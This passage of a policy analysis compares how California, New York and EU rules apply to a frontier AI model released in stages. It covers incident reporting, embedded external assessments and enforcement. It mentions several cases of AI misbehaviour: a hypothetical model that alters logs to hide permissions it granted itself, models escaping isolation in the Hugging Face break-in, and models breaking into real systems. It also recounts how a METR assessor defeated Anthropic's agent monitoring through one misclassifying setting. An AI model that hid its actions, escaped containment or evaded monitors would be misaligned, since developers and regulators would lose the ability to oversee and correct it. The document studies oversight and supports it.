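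The code's safety chapter, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, also requires a signatory to approve a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which here means by day −108. The company already has a framework for its older models, so it may only need to update that one. The AI Office gets the unredacted text, which must include estimates of when the company will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far.

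The public sees little of this. The company must publish a summary of its framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercially sensitive details. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, so the list could reveal the model's name.

Neither California nor New York requires notice when a training run passes 10²⁶ operations. New York requires large developers to register, but the filing describes the company, not its models. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the company to give its names, office addresses, major owners and three contacts. The company must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if that information materially changes or the model changes owners. Training a new model does not by itself require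 a new filing. The state decides what the form contains, so it can ask for more information.

DIGIT, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, runs the register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have registered. The list will show that the invented company trains frontier models, which is probably already known.

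### Staff use from day 0

Once staff are using the model, the company must report the risks of that use to both states. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, by default every three months. New York requires developers to send the same summary to DIGIT.

The interval runs from the company's last summary, not from the day staff start using a model. Suppose the company last reported on day −10, before it had assessed the new model. Its next summary is due around day 80. By then the ten partners will have had the model for five weeks, and the company will have had to publish a report about it. California's officials could first read about the model on the company's website.

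The two states differ on who can change the interval. In California, the company may choose "another reasonable schedule" without the state's agreement, as long as it informs Cal OES in writing. In New York, under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the company must request a different schedule and get DIGIT's agreement. A company could therefore decide on its own to report every six months in California, though whether that schedule is reasonable could be disputed. This would save little work, because the company would still have to send New York a summary every three months until DIGIT agreed otherwise.

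Neither law sets out what a summary must contain or how long it must be. A company could cover five models in two pages without saying which model prompted which concern. It could also rely on the word "any" to say that it has carried out no assessment and has nothing to summarise. That position would be risky for a large developer, which must follow its framework's provisions on assessing internal use. But if the framework calls for an assessment only every six months, the developer may have nothing new to report in some quarters.

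The summaries are confidential. Companies submit them through the same portal as incident reports, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 exempts the summaries from California's public records law.

New York meant to do the same but seems to have made a drafting error. The RAISE Act exempts "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send these summaries is in section 1422. California's equivalent duty is in the same section as its transparency rules, and New York apparently moved the duty without correcting the cross-reference. Someone could request a summary and argue that the exemption doesn't cover it. A court would probably reject that argument, because the act elsewhere describes the submissions as confidential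 and section 1421 contains no internal-use reports that the exemption could cover instead.

New York's officials have more freedom to share the summaries. DIGIT may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could securely exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

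In the EU, the company probably doesn't have to file a separate report for staff use on day 0. It must run the code's lighter tests and keep the risk acceptable, but its full report on the model is due only when it places the model on the market. Whether use by the Dublin staff already counts as placing it on the market is disputed. If it does, the full report is due on day 0 instead of day 45.

### Ten partners on day 45

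The partners are using the model for their own work, so their access counts as deployment in both states. The transparency report is therefore due by the time they start.

The report gives the company's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card containing the same information is enough. New York's list is the same as California's, so one document can serve both states. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the closer match to make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states.

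The public will learn from the report that the model exists and how the company assesses its risks, but may not learn who has access, because neither law requires the company to disclose the number or names of its partners. A limit on who can get the model is arguably a restriction on access and not a condition "on uses", so the company might not have to disclose that the release is limited. Most companies would do so anyway, if only to discourage others from requesting access.

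If the company redacts the report, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. If the company restricted a model because of its hacking ability, the redactions could remove much of what an outside expert would want to read.

Because two of the partners are in the EU, day 45 is also when the company places the model on the European market. By then it must have completed the code's full assessment and given the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. This goes much further than the American document:

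- It justifies in detail why the risk is acceptable, and lists foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.
- It describes how the company has used the model so far, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models.
- It gives all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
- It explains how the versions in use differ in their safeguards and risks.
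- It outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

Unless it asks earlier, the AI Office learns only on day 45 what staff have been doing with the model since day 0.

The company can send most of this up to 15 business days late, around day 66, if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with its justification for going ahead and anything that materially changes the wider risk picture. That order makes sense for a small launch, since the office gets the company's reasons first and the supporting test data later. But partners can use the model for three weeks before the office has the evidence it needs to check those reasons.

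The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report stays confidential, but the company publishes a summary of the risk results and safeguards if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It could probably reuse much of its American transparency report for the summary.

The reporting dates depend on who the partners are. If all ten were outside the EU and used the model only there, the company could delay the model report until it took on its first European user. If all ten were laboratories whose main task was to test the model, the company could also delay the American report, because the state laws do not treat giving them access as deployment.

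### Vetted applicants on day 120, everyone on day 200

In California and New York, the report from day 45 covers both of these steps unless the company substantially modifies the model.

A company would probably have retrained the model at least once in the 155 days between the partners' arrival and general release, and might well have changed it enough to need another report. Companies also tend to publish a system card when they launch a product to the public, whether or not the law requires one. The gap matters more at day 120 than at general release, because nobody outside the programme is paying much attention then. The company may by that point be giving the model to several thousand people it has never worked with, relying on a risk assessment it wrote for ten partners.

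The code handles this better because it calls for an updated model report, as well as a new assessment, when a model's use changes materially. For example, if a company had justified a release on the grounds that it only had to monitor ten organisations, admitting thousands of applicants would be a material change. The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

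For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send a routine update of the report at least every six months, which here means by about day 228. It can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an approved one.

Meanwhile, the confidential summaries continue on about day 80 and day 170, and still cover only internal use. After the transparency report is published, neither state requires regular reports on what partners or applicants do with the model.

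### What counts as an incident

Both states use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident. Three parts require actual harm: death or injury from interference with or theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury from loss of control of a model. The fourth covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it does so in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

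Both states' definitions of a critical safety incident require harm, so a company does not have to report stolen weights as one until someone is hurt. By then, the thieves may have had the model for months. The code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, and the chapter specifically includes theft of the weights, whether by a person or by the model itself.

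The state laws cover some deception for which the code sets no specific reporting deadline. Suppose an engineer finds altered log entries on day 20, and a week later investigators confirm that the model changed them to hide extra permissions it had given itself. If the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, it is an incident in both states even though it did no damage. The code would probably treat it as a near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A near miss can oblige the company to reassess the model and update its report, but it has no reporting deadline of its own.

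Every frontier developer, whatever its size, has to report incidents. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a plain description, and whether it was "associated with internal use of a frontier model". The last item is included, so the duty almost certainly covers models with no outside users.

### The deadlines

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The bill Governor Newsom signed and the codified section that Counsel Stack reproduces both set this limit. New York allows 72 hours, and this period can start sooner because it runs from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

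In the example, New York's deadline would be day 23 if the altered logs were enough for a reasonable belief, or day 30 if the company needed the investigation to form one. California's deadline would be day 35 if the company "discovered" the incident when the engineer found the logs, or day 42 if it did so when investigators explained them. A company could push back its California deadline by investigating slowly, but would find that harder in New York.

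If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority. That authority might be the police or a public health agency rather than the office that handles ordinary reports.

The code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm and run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The deadlines seem to reflect how quickly the regulator might need to act. A cybersecurity breach has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because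 other organisations may still be able to stop an attack that is spreading.

These limits apply to an initial report to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it. The state laws allow a developer to amend its first report but don't require a follow-up. The AI Act only requires a provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so a company like Meta, which has not signed the code, is not bound by the specific deadlines.

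The break-in at Hugging Face shows how these definitions can determine whether an incident must be reported. OpenAI connected its unreleased model to the breach on 20 July 2026. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline was 25 July if the code covered the model. California's deadline was 4 August if the event counted as a critical safety incident. Since no deaths or injuries were reported, it would count only if the model had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI's controls. The models' escape from isolation arguably qualifies. The exception for tests would be a weak defence, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not whether they would escape. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired by 23 July if the act had been in force.

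Both states may also let a developer report under a federal standard instead, if the relevant state office decides that the standard is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. New York would still receive a copy of each report at the same time as the federal government. California's law does not require a copy, so if California accepted a federal standard, Cal OES could receive less information than it does now.

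### The whole timeline

The table assumes that the company last sent its internal-use summaries on day −10 and does not substantially modify the model after day 45.

| Stage | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes the limits, days −117 and −90 | No notice about the model | Company registration must be current; no notice about the model | Notice to the Commission by day −136; framework approved by day −108 and then sent to the AI Office, both confidential | Existing frameworks and New York's list of companies; possibly a name on the Commission's list |
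| Staff use, day 0 | Confidential summary to Cal OES by about day 80 | Confidential summary to DIGIT by about day 80 | Lighter tests; no full model report unless staff use counts as placing on the market | No required report on the model |
| Ten partners, day 45 | Public transparency report by day 45 | Same report, public | Confidential model report by day 45, or interim report then and the rest by about day 66 | Transparency report, with redactions; EU summary if necessary |
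| Vetted applicants, day 120 | No new report; confidential summary around day 170 | Same | Confidential update if the change in use is material | Probably nothing new |
| Everyone, day 200 | No new report | No new report | Confidential update if the change in use is material; routine update by about day 228 unless exempt | The product itself, and whatever the company chooses to publish |
| An incident at any stage | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No individual reports; anonymised yearly totals go to state officials |
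| A model never released | Confidential summaries and incident reports | Registration, confidential summaries and incident reports | Disputed, unless it is a version of a model already on the market | No required report on the model |

The public learns least about a model during training and while only staff are using it. During training the model isn't yet doing any work, but from day 0 it may be writing the company's code and running its experiments, and no law requires the company to tell the public that it exists. Staff-only use lasts 45 days in the example, and continues indefinitely if the company never releases the model.

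Except for the transparency report requirement, the state laws apply in full to an unreleased model, with the same incident deadlines as for a product with millions of users. In the EU, the AI Office might learn of the model indirectly, because a company that uses an unreleased model to help develop one it sells must describe that use, at least in general terms, in its report on the released model.

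Incidents involving an unreleased model may never become public. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report of anonymised, combined information, and DIGIT must do the same from 1 January 2028. Neither act expressly requires the state to publish these yearly reports. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may also have to omit many details to keep readers from guessing which company an incident involved. Members of the public can report incidents in both states, but they are unlikely to know of one inside a company's research cluster.

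California's Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model escaped or what it can attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a company is using a new model much more capable than any it sells. Companies would presumably resist disclosing this because competitors would also like to know it. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports have shown that a developer can disclose an internal model without naming it or revealing how it works.

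New York may be able to require something similar by regulation. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. A rule could, for instance, require a short public notice within 30 days of extensive internal use while keeping the risk assessment confidential.

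## Whether outsiders can check and enforce the limits

Under the state laws and the EU code of practice, the developer assesses its own model, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and writes the account that officials read. In early 2026, Kwon and Casper examined how much regulators could learn about a model that a company uses only internally. They compared the EU AI Act and its code, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps in all four, to varying degrees.

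### The gaps Kwon and Casper found

One gap is unclear scope. The state laws don't define "extensive" internal use, and whether EU law covers internal models depends on a disputed recital. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its main sanction would not deter a company that never planned to release its model. That sanction is a ban on deploying a noncompliant model, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

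Another problem is that the rules require checks at particular moments, while internal models keep changing. Customers want stable versions, but a company's own staff can split a model into variants for different teams and retrain each one every day, so even a quarterly report can be out of date. Under both the state laws and the EU code, the company decides which changes matter enough to trigger a new disclosure or assessment.

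The third gap is that regulators can't see which internal models exist. Internal models don't generate the user complaints, press coverage and outside research that a public product does. Powers to demand information don't help much if officials don't know what to ask for or whom to ask. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and the quarterly summaries that California and New York require leave out the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

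Some of these findings are now out of date. Kwon and Casper found that neither California's nor New York's law provides for an independent check on companies' reports. That is still true, but from 2028 Illinois will require a yearly audit of compliance with its rules on frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to restrict a model to named staff, the auditor would probably have to check whether it did. New York's regulator can now make rules, which could define the law's vague terms. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to inspect models and fine providers, but to use them on an unreleased model it must still learn that the model exists and show that the Act covers it. The federal bill has not become law, and Congress has turned its attention to the FRONTIER Act.

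*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that the code also requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. But that duty is part of the full assessment before a model goes on the market, so it doesn't guarantee that outsiders will examine months of use by staff.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Most of what outsiders know about companies' internal use of AI comes from voluntary reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI in-house. The companies approved which non-public details METR could publish.

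In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring of internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first assessment to embed an outsider in a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found that changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so that Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a reviewer with only a copy of the model would probably have missed it.

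METR has also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February edition did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered the unreleased Model 2 and described in detail how the company monitors internal use.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined that edition's argument about misaligned models. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's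 methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because capabilities are limited, the low rating will not carry over to a stronger model, even if only staff can use it.

This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted their findings or stopped them from publishing. It did neither, though METR made small changes to wording and clarity after Anthropic's comments. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

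Anthropic has since given METR more access. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

But it can still redact the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed an early warning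 threshold. Readers mostly can't check whether the evidence supports these conclusions.

Preparing material for an outsider can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling records for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of about 481 million records, which found no others as serious.

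### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI first let outsiders investigate on site after the Hugging Face break-in. Staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and there were so many records that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

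In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for the other two.

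| Assessor | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their controls in training, testing or internal use; selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | Free discussion only with pre-approved staff; conditions on publishing what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including saved versions of the model and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is only preliminarily agreed |
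| Transluce: six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Transluce's terms matter most for restricted deployment, because they prevent the public from learning what it finds about the models that only OpenAI's staff can use. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, and it will publish a list of the access it requested and the access OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

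Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee who isn't on the approved list can contact the assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes them a poor channel for reporting a problem without management finding out.

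In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it because it is voluntary.

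All four assessments focus on how models behave and how OpenAI monitors them. None appears to cover the limits on who gets access, such as how carefully OpenAI vets applicants to Daybreak or how often someone outside an approved organisation uses its account. An assessor could test the vetting by applying under a false identity, with the agreement of a few senior managers.

### Penalties and who can bring a case

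| Regime | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None of its own; general labour law applies |

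For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while the maximum for a single violation in California would be $1 million. The American fines would matter mainly if violations multiplied or a finding against the company drove away customers. The European Commission can also restrict access to a model, which could cost a developer far more than a fine.

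No regulator appears to have penalised a frontier developer under any of these laws so far, and New York's duties have not yet begun.

California's law came closest to a test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring models at that level to have safeguards against misuse and additional safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the additional safeguards to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The attorney general does not appear to have announced an investigation or brought a case.

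OpenAI's answer may be right, but it shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that the company wrote and can interpret afterwards. A promise to limit a model to "trusted partners" would be open to a similar argument. The complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework, but a similar complaint about a later model would have to start with OpenAI's newer compliance framework.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a related criticism by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who argues that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a prosecutor could argue that the framework fails to meet the law's requirement to address internal use, but would find few specific promises to enforce.

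Outsiders can see so little of a developer's internal use that a case about it would probably start with an employee. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. Other employees, such as a sales engineer who notices that a partner is sharing its login, would have to rely on general employment law for protection. Kwon and Casper note that even a protected employee has to recognise the problem and accept some risk to their career.

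### Proposals to close the gaps

Kwon and Casper describe several options without endorsing one. Duties could begin when a model does work that the company relies on, reaches sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards, whether or not the company calls this research. That test is closely tied to the danger, but regulators would depend on the company's description of the work. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, though it could miss a dangerous model that runs briefly and cover a harmless one that runs constantly. They also discuss access for inspectors, continuous logs of changes, penalties that grow with revenue, and bans on releasing products until the company's internal use complies.

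Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published in June, proposes US laws that would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a high-spending company that keeps its models in-house and sells nothing.

Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, test the company's most capable models, and publish a review that includes whether the redactions were appropriate. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, which current state laws don't require. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors.

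However, the proposal is weaker on partner access than existing law. It would require a system card only when a developer releases a model for "general access". A developer that gave a model to fifty partners would have to include it in the next risk report, which might be almost six months away. SB 53 requires a public report by the time the first partner starts using the model.

Anthropic also suggests ways for a government agency to block dangerous models. The agency could act if an evaluator had too little time or access, or if a review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite active safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on who may use a model already in service. To keep the agency from abusing these powers, the law might require it to go to court and bar it from acting on its own view of the risk.

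Anthropic argued in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in the autumn drew criticism over how it would override state laws. Mowshowitz thought it would displace so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

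Charnock and colleagues propose building on the embedded assessments by keeping evaluators inside companies continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Companies could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board and eventually to a government body.

### The case against more duties

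The most practical objection to on-site review is the money and staff time it takes. An on-site team needs vetting, equipment, supervision and the time of engineers who would otherwise be working on safety or security. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so evaluators who move into one company may have to drop tests of other companies' models. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. If a law immediately required many more reviews, they might be superficial, and companies could look for the most lenient reviewer.

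Secrecy is a more serious objection, because evaluators learn how a company trains its models and where its defences are weak, and a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have shown how to manage this risk. In patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on its own secured computers and cannot take copies away. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

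Legal exposure is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. An AI company that invites close scrutiny may likewise create evidence for its opponents, which a company can avoid by refusing. This gives some companies a reason to resist assessments, but it is also an argument for making them compulsory, so that more open companies are not at a disadvantage.

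More duties could also slow ordinary research. Researchers may alter an experimental model several times a day, and a formal review of every change would halt much of their work. Kwon and Casper accept that overly broad rules could discourage useful experiments. Lawmakers could exempt all testing, but that would leave out cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. A narrower exemption might cover only models in a sealed environment and require a review before a model gets internet access or permission to change important code. The company would still need to verify that the environment was sealed, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both failed to do.

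A review can delay a company's work, but so can an accident. OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If an outside team had found the weakness beforehand, the company might have lost less time.
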